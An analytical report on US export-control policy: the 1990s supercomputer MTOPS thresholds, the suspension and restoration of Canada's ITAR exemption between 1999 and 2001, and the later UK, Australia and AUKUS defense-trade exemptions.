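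The notice requirement covered an Apple personal computer that went on sale in 1999. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists the computer's chip, Motorola's 400-megahertz G4, at 2,469 MTOPS, 23% above the 2,000 MTOPS at which notice became compulsory. Clinton's proposed new level of 6,500 MTOPS would have exempted it.

The President sent his report to Congress on July 26, 1999, and the new level took effect 181 days later, on January 23, 2000. Apple introduced its desktop computer in September, so the machine was subject to the old level for between 115 and 144 days, depending on the day it went on sale. British, Japanese and South Korean customers could buy it immediately. An exporter selling it to a civilian in Israel had to give ten days' notice and name the final user, and one selling it to an Israeli military buyer needed an individual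 license.

Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for a coalition of computer manufacturers at the House Committee on Armed Services hearing, said that Apple was forgoing sales of tens of thousands of machines in Tier 3 that quarter. Apple sold through distributors, who resold to other distributors, so it could not name the final user when it exported a machine. Milhollin saw no real burden in filling out a form and waiting ten days. His argument applies much better to a single large computer sold directly to a laboratory than to a desktop sold through several dealers.

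Hoydysh wanted Congress to cut its 180-day review to 30 days, because many products stayed on the market for less than six months. Milhollin was content with 180 days. Stephen Bryen, a former head of the Pentagon office that reviewed technology exports, thought 180 days was reasonable for true supercomputers but far too long for small machines. By January 2001, the wait had fallen to 60 days.

The main revisions show how fast the limits rose, in MTOPS:

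| Announced | License limit, Tier 2 | License limit, civilian buyers in Tier 3 | Notice level, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000, from February 3, 1998 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 23, 2000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 26, 2001 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | Notices ended on March 20, 2001 |

License limits could change quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised them for Tier 2 and for civilian buyers in Tier 3 on August 3, 1999, about a week after the President's report. It also moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic from Tier 2 to Tier 1; the last three had joined NATO that March. A further revision in February 2000 raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 to 20,000. The bureau's *Revisions to License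 Exception CTP* (2000) appeared about six weeks after the August 2000 announcement.

Congressional review delayed changes to the notice level. Exporters waited 180 days for the 28,000 MTOPS level, which applied for only 22 days before the next change ended the notices.

### Could anyone still control these computers?

The case for relaxing the limits rested largely on a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread for governments to control, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The machines were getting smaller and cheaper, resellers handled many of the sales, and owners could add processors without the manufacturer's help. Customers began replacing a model after it had been on the market for about two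 years, and the manufacturer might not know where the old machines went. The researchers judged that stopping every leak would cost too much.

GAO found no data behind this conclusion. The study did not estimate the cost of control, and its estimates of the number of machines that would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, but it could not, because the US government did not systematically collect the information. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when their main study held that computers twice as fast were already impossible to control.

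The two sides also disagreed about what would make a control pointless. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) applied the legal test of "foreign availability", which is met if buyers can get comparable goods in sufficient quantity from non-American suppliers that do not restrict them. GAO found that buyers could not. American companies competed mainly with one another and reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3. Japan and Germany, home to most of the foreign competitors, had similar export controls.

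Commerce called this test a Cold War concept and said the relevant measure was the number of such computers in circulation anywhere, including American ones. The objection is fair, since a product that only American firms make can still leak if resellers handle it in large numbers. But Commerce gave GAO no evidence for its claim that millions might already be in use.

Other governments tended to agree with Commerce. In 1998, according to *High Performance Computers*, 31 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that succeeded COCOM, supported ending controls on computers below 4,000 MTOPS. Only the United States and the United Kingdom objected. Commerce, which was enforcing the U.S. controls, cited its allies' position as evidence about them and conceded that the controls were becoming less likely to achieve their purpose.

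An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons program most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had just gathered data from their own tests, could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, which were already below the 7,000 MTOPS license limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers.

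GAO reported that the President's justification for the July 1999 changes did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable" and did not include the assessment of security effects that the law required. The new limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, 12,300 MTOPS, closely matched the estimated speed of an eight-processor Intel computer (12,251 MTOPS) that manufacturers expected to sell from mid-2000. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would make millions of four- and eight-processor machines, but an industry forecast it had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines.

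By December 2000, GAO had become more critical of the controls themselves. Its *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people were linking ordinary computers into clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the Tier 3 limit. A limit on individual machines could not prevent this because the parts were readily available. A research center in India had already built a cluster.

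GAO had come close to Commerce's practical conclusion, though it still considered the official justifications inadequate. The President's August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that the government's own study had identified for computers up to the new limit. Clusters were also not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

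MTOPS had become a poor measure as well. It depended mostly on a chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could reach its memory and how well the machine's parts were connected. Two computers with the same rating could differ in actual performance by a factor of two. Bryen had suggested exempting any computer with fewer than eight processors, so that reviewers could concentrate on the large parallel machines used in weapons research. That would have freed desktops without a new speed limit each time chips improved, but it would not have stopped anyone from linking the desktops together.

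### The merger of Tiers 1 and 2

On January 19, 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration abolished Tier 2 and moved its countries into Tier 1. It said they posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States, but it did not assess them individually. It raised the limit for Tier 3 to 85,000 MTOPS, this time citing the clusters. It also moved Lithuania from Tier 3 to Tier 1, but the law delayed that move by 120 days, until May 19, because the country was leaving Tier 3.

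Five years after the tiers began, the list of countries that could receive any American computer without a license grew from about 30 to more than 130, including Burma and Somalia. This gave South Korean buyers the same access as Japanese ones.

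## Canada's exemption from US arms licensing and its suspension in 1999

From 1954, American companies could send many unclassified military items to Canada without a license, an exemption no other country had. In April 1999 the State Department suspended part of the exemption after finding that some goods had gone on from Canada to China, Iran and Pakistan. Many items stayed exempt throughout. The department restored most of the exemption in May 2001, after Canada had changed its own law.

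### What Canada can receive without a license

The exemption covers certain unclassified items for use in Canada by public authorities and registered persons, including companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department's *Exports to Canada* (2001), a guide for exporters, adds that at a registered company, only Canadian nationals, dual nationals and permanent residents may have access to the goods. A temporary foreign worker there needs the department's written approval.

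Sales large enough to require notice to Congress still need a license. So does everything on the excluded-items list, which in 2001 included complete aircraft, firearms, naval nuclear propulsion, classified items and anything covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles.

Retransfers within Canada or to a third country still need the State Department's approval, as they do for licensed goods. An American exporter that knows the item will go on to a third country needs a license before shipping it to Canada. According to FindLaw's *§ 22.126.5 Canadian exemptions* (2025), this applies even if the Canadian buyer will first build the item into another product.

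### The cases behind the change

GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) summarizes 19 criminal investigations and seizures that the State Department linked to the exemption, but does not name the companies. Three of the cases were completed diversions. In one, a major American defense company used the exemption to send components, manuals and technical data to its Canadian plant, which then exported communications systems to Pakistan and trained the Pakistani army to use them. The State Department had previously refused to allow such sales because Congress prohibited them. In another, 58 armored vehicles originally sold to the Canadian armed forces reached Iran through Europe. In the third, a Chinese national set up a company in Canada, bought a long-range infrared camera under the exemption, shipped it to China and then ordered 400 more.

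The other 16 cases were attempts or technical violations. In one, an Iranian intelligence group set up a Canadian company to buy parts for Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. US officials tried and failed to get extradition, and the case was dismissed. In another, a Canadian company tried to sell 35 American helicopters to undercover agents posing as brokers for Iraq.

Eleven of the 19 cases involved goods for China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan or Sudan. Several others involved goods for friendly destinations, such as fighter parts bound for New Zealand and a radar for Taiwan that had a Canadian export license but no American approval. In those cases the United States lost control over retransfer, but the goods did not go to an adversary.

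The exemption was not responsible for all 19 cases. GAO's accounts mention someone using it, or planning to, in only ten. Complete helicopters, for instance, already needed a license for Canada under the 1994 rules. But the list probably misses some leaks. US officials caught at least five shipments from Canada because they passed through the United States, and goods leaving directly from a Canadian port would have avoided that check.

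American exporters also made 23 voluntary disclosures of improper use, most of them after April 1999. In a few, the exporter had supplied technical manuals or software engineering support that the State Department, after consulting the Defense Department, said it would probably have refused to license. Nobody knows how many proper exports took place under the exemption, so a rate of diversion cannot be calculated from these cases.

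### April 1999

The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1999) took effect on April 12, the day of publication. Exporters relying on a withdrawn part of the exemption had 30 days to apply for a license or stop.

The department gave several reasons. At a 1998 summit, President Clinton had agreed with other leaders in the Americas to tighten controls on firearms. Companies were disclosing more violations, and unregistered companies were using the exemption. The department also said that the absence of licenses had "eliminated documentation" and made it impossible to review significant transactions.

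GAO's comparison of the three versions of the rule shows how the exemption narrowed and then partly widened:

| | 1994 | April 1999 | May 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible private recipients | Canadian citizens | Canadian citizens | Registered persons and companies |
| Firearms | License for fully automatic weapons not going to a Canadian government body | License for all | License for all |
| Non-nuclear missiles and rockets | Exempt | License | Exempt unless covered by the missile regime |
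| Unclassified military encryption | Exempt | License | Exempt |
| Advanced infrared detectors | Exempt | Exempt | License |

Two changes in interpretation hurt Canadian companies as much as the longer list of excluded items. *Conflicts on Export Controls and Defense Trade Matters* (Murphy and Forsythe, 2000), a conference talk giving the Canadian side, describes both. The State Department held that the exemption did not cover much of the technical data that companies had been sending under it. It also decided that a Canadian with a second citizenship did not count as a Canadian citizen under the rule. About half the population of metropolitan Toronto was foreign-born, and probably every major Canadian manufacturer employed many dual citizens. An employer that kept them away from American technology risked human rights complaints, which some employees did file.

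### What the return to licensing cost

There seems to be no public count of the extra licenses that resulted. The nearest figure comes from Werner Schmidt, an opposition member of parliament, in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #130 of the 36th Parliament, 2nd session* (2000). He said the change could affect $1 billion of the $5 billion in business done by high-technology, aerospace and defense companies in Canada. That is the value of trade exposed to the new rules, not of sales lost. In the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce* (2000), a senator asked for the yearly cost, and an official replied that the government did not know exactly how much was at stake.

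The effect on bidding is clearer. Canadian firms mostly supplied parts to larger American contractors, which often wanted bids within about 90 days. Contractors now needed State Department clearance before they could send technical details to a Canadian bidder, and according to Murphy and Forsythe, that clearance would not arrive in time.

GAO found that the State Department took an average of 46 days to review a license application in fiscal 2000, across all destinations. At that speed a Canadian company would have had 44 days left to prepare its bid, so the claim that clearance always came too late looks exaggerated. But the average excludes the time the contractor needed to prepare its application, and some reviews took much longer. A contractor with a qualified American supplier also had little reason to wait for clearance.

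### The agreement with Canada

The State Department said it had made the changes in consultation with Canada, but the Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program* calls them unilateral. Ten days after the changes took effect, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed on a 120-day review, Canada's minister, Lloyd Axworthy, told parliament (openparliament.ca). The review period ended in August without a settlement.

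Canada accepted that its controls had gaps. It had made a general commitment not to let American goods be re-exported to destinations that concerned the US government, but its export law did not cover all of those goods. For example, radiation-hardened microchips and equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons could leave Canada without a Canadian license. Canadian law also did not regulate who could handle such goods inside the country.

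On October 8, 1999, the two governments announced an agreement in principle. According to the joint statement in USIS Washington File's *U.S. and Canada Working Towards Harmonized Defense Export Controls* (1999), Canada would control every item on the US Munitions List. If that met American concerns, the United States would restore many of the provisions it had withdrawn and might exempt some additional items.

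Citizenship was the hardest point. Canada refused to treat people as security risks because of their nationality, and proposed instead to register companies and have them screen their employees. Its parliament passed the necessary law, Bill S-25, in October 2000. Companies that handle controlled goods must register, appoint an official responsible for them, and accept government inspections. The minister can refuse or revoke a registration on security grounds, and the most serious offenses carry up to ten years in prison and a fine of $2 million. Officials expected the program to cost the government $2.5–3 million a year.

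The registration rules came into force on April 30, 2001, and the new American exemption followed on May 30. The return to licensing had lasted 779 days. The governments took 179 days to reach an agreement in principle and another 600 to settle the details and put it into effect.

Washington now accepted dual nationals and permanent residents who worked for registered companies. It also exempted some items that had needed a license even before 1999, including certain defense services such as technical help. But any company that had not registered by May 30 lost its license-free access. Because Canada had excused its state-owned corporations from registering, the State Department generally required licenses for exports to them.

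### How exporters misread the rules

GAO interviewed 12 companies that used the exemption and found that they disagreed about what it meant. Before April 1999, some had sent technical data to Canadian manufacturers without a license, though the State Department believed they needed one. After the 2001 revision, exporters had to report twice a year on activities "authorized under this section". Two companies took the phrase to mean defense services only, because it appeared in a paragraph about services. Another also reported its exports of goods and technical data, as the department wanted.

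The State Department was inconsistent too. Customs officers stopped an exporter shipping smokeless powder for ammunition several times and asked the department whether the exemption applied. Twice it said yes, but the next time it said the powder was missile technology and needed a license. The department also gave both answers about a second exporter of the same type of powder.

Soon after the 2001 changes, an exporter planned to bring target aircraft into the United States temporarily for a NATO exercise. The State Department wrongly said that the new exemption did not allow this. The exporter canceled its plans, and the organizers canceled the remaining exercises.

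The department replied that most of GAO's examples dated from 1999 and 2000, before the new rules, and that it saw no harm in exporters applying for licenses they did not need. GAO answered that these applications used up scarce staff time. The two also disagreed about the status of the department's answers to questions from Customs. Customs sent about 1,500 of these questions a year, covering exports to all destinations. The department called its answers the best advice available at short notice, but Customs treated them as formal rulings and could seize a shipment based on one.

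### Enforcement without a license record

A license lists what the exporter may ship, how much and to whom. For an exempt shipment, the customs officer had only the exporter's declaration, which was often vague and sometimes missing. To check it, the officer had to look up whether the company was registered, search another database for past violations, and work out from the regulations whether the item qualified. At a land crossing, the exporter handed over the declaration as the truck arrived. The State Department received copies of the declarations but had not systematically analyzed them.

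Customs had about 400 of its 7,500 inspectors working on exports at 301 ports, and it inspected less than 1% of exports. At one port, only one inspector handled exports full time, and nobody checked them when that inspector was off duty. The staff shortage also weakened the policing of licensed exports, so the exemption did not cause every gap GAO found. Prosecutors had to prove that an exporter had broken the law on purpose, which was harder when documents such as the export declaration were missing. Some customs agents told GAO that even with the documents, cases involving the exemption normally involved undercover operations and often took a long time.

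Canada's export controls have a similar gap for exports to the United States. About half of Canada's military exports go there without individual permits, case-by-case review or public reporting, according to JURIST's *Canadian MPs reject arms oversight bill as Canadian weapons components flow* (2026). In March 2026 the House of Commons defeated a bill to end this arrangement. The bill's supporters objected to the arrangement mainly on human rights grounds.

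### Did the repair work?

The Canadian case is direct evidence that goods exported under an exemption for a close ally can be diverted. It also shows that a partner can regain access by bringing its law closer to the exporter's. The evidence that Canada's new law reduced diversion is weaker, because neither government published a count of cases before and after 2001.

Registration probably helped most against front companies. An American exporter could now look up a buyer on a public Canadian list, and a newly formed company buying infrared cameras for China would first have had to pass a security assessment. The United States also put advanced infrared detectors back under license. Registration would have done less to stop the sale to Pakistan, since the Canadian plant of a major American defense company would probably have qualified.

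A government risk assessment in 2008–09 found possible security gaps in Canada's system, and Canada phased in stricter screening between 2011 and 2014. Canada and the United States did not fully settle the treatment of dual nationals until August 2011. Some Canadian companies thought the controls had become excessive. An industry paper on defenceandsecurity.ca called the list of controlled goods out of date and the program "unnecessarily constraining".

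By 2002 the United States was negotiating similar exemptions with the United Kingdom and Australia, and Congress had required a binding agreement and comparable export controls for any new country exemption. GAO advised the government to settle the points that had caused trouble with Canada before it granted another exemption: which items both countries would control, which would still need licenses, who could have access to them, and what would happen to American parts built into foreign products. It also recommended regular reviews of each exemption and enough enforcement to catch and prosecute violators.

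The State Department said it would work with law enforcement agencies on these lessons but did not say how. Customs agreed to update its guidance and reassess the threat on the northern border by the end of 2002. It also warned that, without more staff and money, it could police new exemptions for Australia and the United Kingdom only through spot checks.

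## The UK and Australia: from the 2007 treaties to the AUKUS exemption

The United States was negotiating license exemptions with the United Kingdom and Australia in 2002, but they never took effect. In 2007 it instead signed a Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty with each country, but exporters could not use either treaty until the following decade. A broader exemption began on September 1, 2024, as part of AUKUS, the security partnership that the three governments had announced in 2021. By the end of 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organizations had enrolled in the exemption, but there is much less evidence about how much trade they do under it.

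### The treaties and why exporters kept applying for licenses

The British treaty entered into force in April 2012 and the Australian one in May 2013, roughly five and six years after they were signed. (A Congressional Research Service brief has the Australian treaty entering into force first.) Each treaty lets American companies send certain military items without a license to an "approved community" of government bodies and companies in the partner country. Members can also pass the items to one another. The trade must serve an agreed purpose, such as a combined military operation or a joint development program, and many sensitive items still need a license.

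There seem to be no public figures for trade under the treaties, but indirect evidence suggests exporters used them little. In December 2025, more than a decade after the treaties gave exporters a way to ship without a license, the State Department still described Australia and the UK as ordinarily among the most commonly licensed destinations for American munitions. This is not proof, because two large customers could generate many license applications even if exporters used the treaties heavily. But Congress also created a new exemption for the same two countries, which it would have had little reason to do if the old one had worked well.

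The excluded items are part of the explanation. The treaties also became less useful after they took effect, because the Obama administration moved many less sensitive items from State Department to Commerce Department control, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Exporters of those items no longer needed a treaty, and the items left on the munitions list were more likely to be too sensitive for the treaties to cover. Paperwork probably discouraged companies too. The treaty rules set their own requirements for marking goods, naming consignees and keeping records, and a company with experienced licensing staff had little reason to learn a second system that covered only some of its products.

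The treaties are broader in one respect than the AUKUS exemption that succeeded them. They include a procedure for sales large enough to require notice to Congress, and companies told the State Department they could use this procedure without applying for a license. The exemption does not cover such sales.

### From announcement to first shipment

AUKUS has two parts. Pillar One is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar Two is to develop other advanced military technology jointly. Other laws govern most of the submarine work, so the new exemption matters mainly for Pillar Two and for ordinary defense trade. A transfer does not have to support an AUKUS project to qualify for the exemption.

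Congress created the exemption in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, which became law on December 22, 2023. To qualify, Australia and the UK had to meet every element of one part of the existing test of comparable export controls and certain elements of another part. Once the executive branch certified to Congress that a country had done so, the State Department had to exempt it "immediately".

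Australia had to change its law first. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act created offenses for passing controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, for sending on Australian goods already exported, and for providing controlled military services to foreigners. The act received royal assent on April 8, 2024 (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Licence free Environment*, 2024). Later that month, the State Department updated Congress on its progress but did not yet certify either ally (Harris, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*, 2024). It certified both on August 15, and the exemption began 17 days later.

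Setting up the exemption therefore took 254 days from the enactment of the American law, or almost three years from the announcement of AUKUS. Either way, it was faster than the treaties. Congress helped by naming the two countries and leaving the executive branch little room to bargain over individual benefits the way it had bargained with Switzerland, Finland and South Korea in the 1980s.

The speed weakened the comparability test. The State Department certified Australia's controls before the new Australian law had taken effect, so it was judging the law as written, with no record of Australia enforcing it. Criminal penalties for the new offenses did not apply until March 1, 2025, six months into the exemption.

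### A sale under the exemption

Suppose an American manufacturer receives a commercial order for forty radar processors from the Australian Department of Defence. Under section 126.7 of the ITAR, it can ship them without a license if the sale passes these checks:

- The seller, the buyer and any broker are all eligible.
- The processors are going to, or moving within, the territory of Australia, the UK or the United States.
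- They are not on the excluded-items list, which the rule calls the Excluded Technology List.
- The shipment is below the value at which the executive branch must notify Congress, and the deal does not involve manufacturing "significant military equipment" abroad.

The manufacturer makes these checks itself and does not have to ask DDTC, the State Department's licensing office, before each shipment. It must still keep records and tell the buyer which exemption it used. Classified items can also qualify, which makes the exemption broader than Canada's.

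Retransfers are also easier. The department needs no American approval to send the processors on to an Australian repair firm later, as long as the firm is an approved user. Sending ten of them to New Zealand would still require American approval, and perhaps Australian approval too.

American controls can also cover foreign products designed with American know-how. If an American engineer helps a British company design a sensor under the exemption, the sensor becomes subject to the ITAR, and the company needs American approval to sell it to anyone other than the three countries' approved users. According to the State Department, an older, narrower authorization for Americans working abroad does not bring the foreign product under American control. A British company that hopes to export its sensor to Poland or Japan may therefore prefer the older route, even though it has to wait for approval.

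### Enrolling approved users

American companies qualify if they are registered with DDTC and eligible for export licenses. British and Australian companies must be approved as "Authorized Users". A company applies through its own government and signs terms and conditions. That government and the United States then vet it. If it passes, DDTC adds it to a list on a restricted website, where exporters can look it up.

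The enrollment terms include promises not to pass items on without permission. These promises replace a certificate that buyers must otherwise sign for classified items and significant military equipment, so some of the paperwork happens at enrollment instead of at each sale.

Everyone who has access to a controlled item must be eligible. Many shipping companies never have such access, but freight forwarders often do, because they have to open or process what they handle. If nine companies on a project have enrolled and one small subcontractor has not, any transaction that includes the subcontractor needs another form of authorization. The exemption therefore becomes more useful to each company as its suppliers enroll, and it was least useful at the beginning.

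The State Department says the number of users passed 700 within 16 months of the start. Its December 2025 rule gives no average enrollment time, so the wait to enroll cannot be compared with the licensing delays that enrollment removes. One commenter told the department that British companies were still unclear about the process, which had delayed them. The department replied that the UK Ministry of Defence had since published more guidance.

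Dual nationality, which had divided the United States and Canada for years, caused less trouble with the UK and Australia. British or Australian citizens who also hold another citizenship may receive classified items if they work for an eligible organization and have a security clearance equivalent to the American "secret" level or higher.

### The Excluded Technology List

US law requires some of the exclusions on the list, and officials chose the others. The list covers many items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and some classified countermeasures, encryption systems and intelligence equipment. It also covers much of the know-how for designing and building crewed submarines, even though submarines are the best-known part of AUKUS.

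The State Department shortened the list of exclusions after publishing a draft in May 2024. It removed all the exclusions for software source code, the exclusion for drone flight control systems, and several for classified manufacturing know-how. But at the Defense Department's request it added classified electronic equipment used for intelligence, because each release of the American data built into such equipment needs its own decision. It promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

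Companies asked to decide for themselves whether a part was "for use in rocket systems" and therefore excluded, arguing that they already make this judgment when they fill in a license application. The State Department refused because an official can correct a mistake on an application before anything leaves the country, while nobody reviews an exempt shipment beforehand. Experience with Canada supports the department's decision, since exporters there had misread a similar exemption for years. As a result, the exclusion is broader than the law strictly requires, and some harmless parts still need licenses.

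The list can apply even when no American hardware or data is transferred. One commenter described an American company advising the Australian Department of Defence on a classified intelligence system, using only information the Australians had supplied. The State Department confirmed that classified services for such a system need approval, but added that a service does not count as classified just because the adviser must read classified papers. This will help some consultants, though they will still find it hard to tell which services count as classified.

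### Forces outside the three countries

The original exemption applied only within the three countries. A company could send a spare part to a British unit in England without a license, but not to the same unit when it deployed to the Middle East. This limit was awkward because the allies' forces often operate far from home, and several commenters objected to it in 2024.

The State Department said the law creating the exemption did not reach beyond the three countries' territories. Its December 2025 final rule instead added a separate exemption for supporting their armed forces. It covers temporary imports into the United States, as well as reexports and retransfers of items originally exported under a license or other approval. Contractors working under contract with the forces, either embedded in them or alongside them, can use it only to provide support on site or to bring the equipment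 home afterwards.

This second exemption is still subject to the excluded-items list and the value limits. It does not cover a first export from the United States, so an American factory sending a new part directly to a British unit abroad needs another authorization.

### Deadlines for everything else

Exports that cannot use an exemption qualify for faster licensing under section 126.15 of the ITAR. Congress set limits of 30 days for applications connected with government-to-government agreements and 45 days for all others. Any person in Australia, the UK or Canada can benefit, whether or not they are an Authorized User. The limits do not apply to requests from British or Australian companies to retransfer items they already have.

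The rule for missed deadlines is weaker than the one COCOM members had in 1985, when a missed deadline usually meant automatic approval. Here officials must meet the time limits only "to the extent practicable", and a late application stays pending. One commenter feared that officials would deny applications or return them without action as the deadline approached. The State Department replied that it had no such policy and that a second official checks every return. It did not publish the share of applications returned, which would have been better evidence. For South Korea, that share was nearly 28%.

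Reviews have been much faster than the limits. Over three months, the department compared license requests for Australia and the UK with the excluded-items list. It found that the list would have barred about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, less than half the 43-day average for all munitions applications.

That result comes from a favorable period. From September 2024, the department gave priority to every application for Australia and the UK while companies learned the new rules, including applications for exports that could have used the exemption. It has since limited priority to exports that no exemption covers. A cautious exporter that applies for a license it does not need may now wait longer, although officials should have fewer priority cases to handle.

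### What an 18% exclusion rate means for a project

A project usually involves more than one transfer. Suppose it needs ten, and each has an 18% chance of being on the excluded-items list, independently of the others. The chance that all ten avoid the list is 0.82 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 14%. The chance that at least one needs a license is therefore

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%.

A project with only four transfers has a better than even chance of needing a licence. If officials halved the exclusion rate to 9%, the chance for a ten-transfer project would still be about 61%. To lower that chance to 50%, they would have to cut the rate to 6.7%.

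Independence is often a poor assumption. Ten parts of the same missile would probably all be excluded, while ten parts of the same truck would all be exempt. If either all or none of the transfers needed a license, the chance of needing one would be only 18%. The chance for a real project is likely to be somewhere between that and the figure that assumes independence.

The 18% figure also covers only license requests, not all trade. The final rule does not give dates for the three months of monitoring. If the exemption was already in use, many companies with eligible items would have stopped applying for licenses, leaving a higher proportion of excluded items among the remaining requests. On the other hand, the figure includes only exclusions due to the list. Some of the other 82% may have failed a different condition, such as the requirement that recipients be enrolled.

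A project can need licenses without being delayed for long. The ten-transfer project would need 1.8 licenses on average. If the company applies for each one only when it reaches that stage of the work, and each review takes 16.6 days, it loses about 30 days. If it identifies the excluded items at the start and applies for all the licenses together, it loses perhaps two or three weeks, and may be able to do other work in the meantime. Quick licensing therefore helps a complex project as much as a shorter list of excluded items would, provided officials can keep up the pace.

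### The Australian and British schemes

The American exemption covers items under American export controls, including those that have already reached a British or Australian company. Australia and the UK control their own exports separately, so each had to create its own exemption. The Australian Department of Defence's *Generational export reforms to boost AUKUS trade and collaboration* (2024) announced on August 16, 2024, that the three sets of "reciprocal national exemptions" were complete.

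Australia's exemption covers both military and dual-use goods. The exporter must register as a user, and the recipient must be a citizen, permanent resident, company or government body of one of the three AUKUS countries. The goods must be going to a place in one of those countries and must not be on Australia's exclusion list. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the exporter must also notify it through an online portal before each export or supply, which gives officials a record without making the exporter wait for permission. For items under the ITAR, an Australian company also needs the American certification and can trade only with other Authorized Users.

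Advance notice addresses the lack of records that had troubled American officials under Canada's exemption. The American exemption has no equivalent. Exporters must keep records and, for many physical shipments, file customs data, but when a company emails a technical drawing to Australia, the company may hold the only record.

The UK kept its license requirement but issued an open general license, a standing permission that covers many exporters and so works much like an exemption. According to *Notice to Exporters Update 2025/26 Dated 2nd October 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the British trade consultancy Strong & Herd, both the exporter and the recipient must belong to the "Authorised User Community", whose members enroll in coordination with DDTC. This is stricter than the Australian scheme, which lets a registered exporter supply any company in the three countries if no American-controlled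 items are involved.

Each government has its own list of exclusions, and the lists differ. An Australian company that adds its own software to an American sensor and sends the result to Britain has to check the American list for the sensor and the Australian list for the export. An exclusion on either list can stop the shipment. The State Department said it would align the lists where practicable, but that they would never match perfectly because they are based on different national control lists. A project manager therefore cannot treat the three countries as a single license-free area.

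### How much trade has moved

Before the exemption began, Jervis-Bardy, in *AUKUS*, reported claims that it would cover more than 70% of American defense exports to Australia and more than 80% of British ones, and that American approvals had taken up to 18 months. The 70% figure presumably refers to commercial exports, since the exemption cannot cover sales by the US government.

The only figures for actual trade come from Australia, and they are old. In February 2025, the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025) reported that more than 210 companies had access and that license-free exports to the UK and the United States had exceeded A$25 million in under six months, or about A$119,000 per company. The government had budgeted A$28 million to implement the reforms, according to Defence Connect's *Industry uplift underway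 during export licence-free environment with UK, US*. Trade in the first months was bound to be small, because companies were still enrolling and many had contracts that already had permits. But the figures cover only exports from Australia, so they don't show whether the Australian forces received American equipment sooner.

More recently, North America's share of the permits Australia issued fell from an average of 28% in the year to June 2024 to 16% the next year and 14% in the year to June 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). The timing fits a shift to license-free trade, but the share could also have fallen because permits for other regions grew. Europe's share rose from 22% to 36% over the same period. North America's share had recovered to 20% by the last quarter.

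Many exports to the United States and the UK still need Australian permits, even though the AUKUS exemption was built for those two partners. In the year to June 2026, Australia issued 213 munitions permits and 48 dual-use permits for the United States, and 120 munitions permits and 28 dual-use permits for the UK. It issued as many munitions permits for New Zealand, which is outside AUKUS, as for the United States. These counts do not measure the value of the trade, and exporters do not have to use the permits they receive.

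Australian reviews were fairly quick in any case. Officials assessed 83% of non-sensitive applications within 15 days and 88% of sensitive or complex ones within 35. An exporter that ships to the United States once or twice a year might reasonably decide that enrolling and learning new rules is not worth the trouble.

Nobody appears to have published a count of diversions or violations under the exemption. Two commenters opposed it in 2024 because they thought it could lead to unsecured arms trade, and the State Department answered that the partners shared security standards. Double vetting should make it harder for a front company to join than it was in Canada before 2001. It would do less to stop an established company that enrolled honestly and later misused an item. Some users may also leave the list without other companies noticing. When a commenter asked the governments to announce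 removals, the State Department replied that exporters are responsible for checking the list.

### Industry's complaints

Companies had two chances to comment on the rule. The State Department accepted several practical requests. For example, it let British and Australian national government departments use the exemption without being listed individually, and it aligned the users' terms with its ordinary rules on disclosing violations. But it rejected most proposals to free more trade from licensing.

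| Complaint or request | State Department's reply |
|---|---|
| Enrollment is slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries | All three governments treat it as a priority and have already simplified it |
| The United States repeats vetting that its allies have done | Approval by both governments makes the vetting comprehensive |
| Exporters must look up users by hand | The department is exploring improvements to the list |
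| The excluded-items list is burdensome | The critics gave no specific examples, and officials will review the list yearly |
| Excluding submarine know-how will disrupt AUKUS | Case-by-case review is needed to protect critical technology, and the faster deadlines apply |
| Large sales should not need a license as well as notice to Congress | The law requires the notice, and such sales generally deserve individual review |
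| The deadlines should be 15 and 21 days | Congress set them at 30 and 45 |

The department's reply about the burden of the list is fair to the two commenters it addressed, but others did identify specific entries, including submarine data and missile components, and the department kept those too. Its strongest argument is that reviews are fast. A broad list does limited harm if reviews of excluded items really take 16.6 days, but the complaint becomes much more serious if reviews slow down, because the same companies will be waiting for approval on most of their larger projects.

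The case for a second US check is stronger if the United States has rejected many companies that London or Canberra had approved. If it has rejected almost none, the check mainly adds time. The State Department has not published how many it has rejected.

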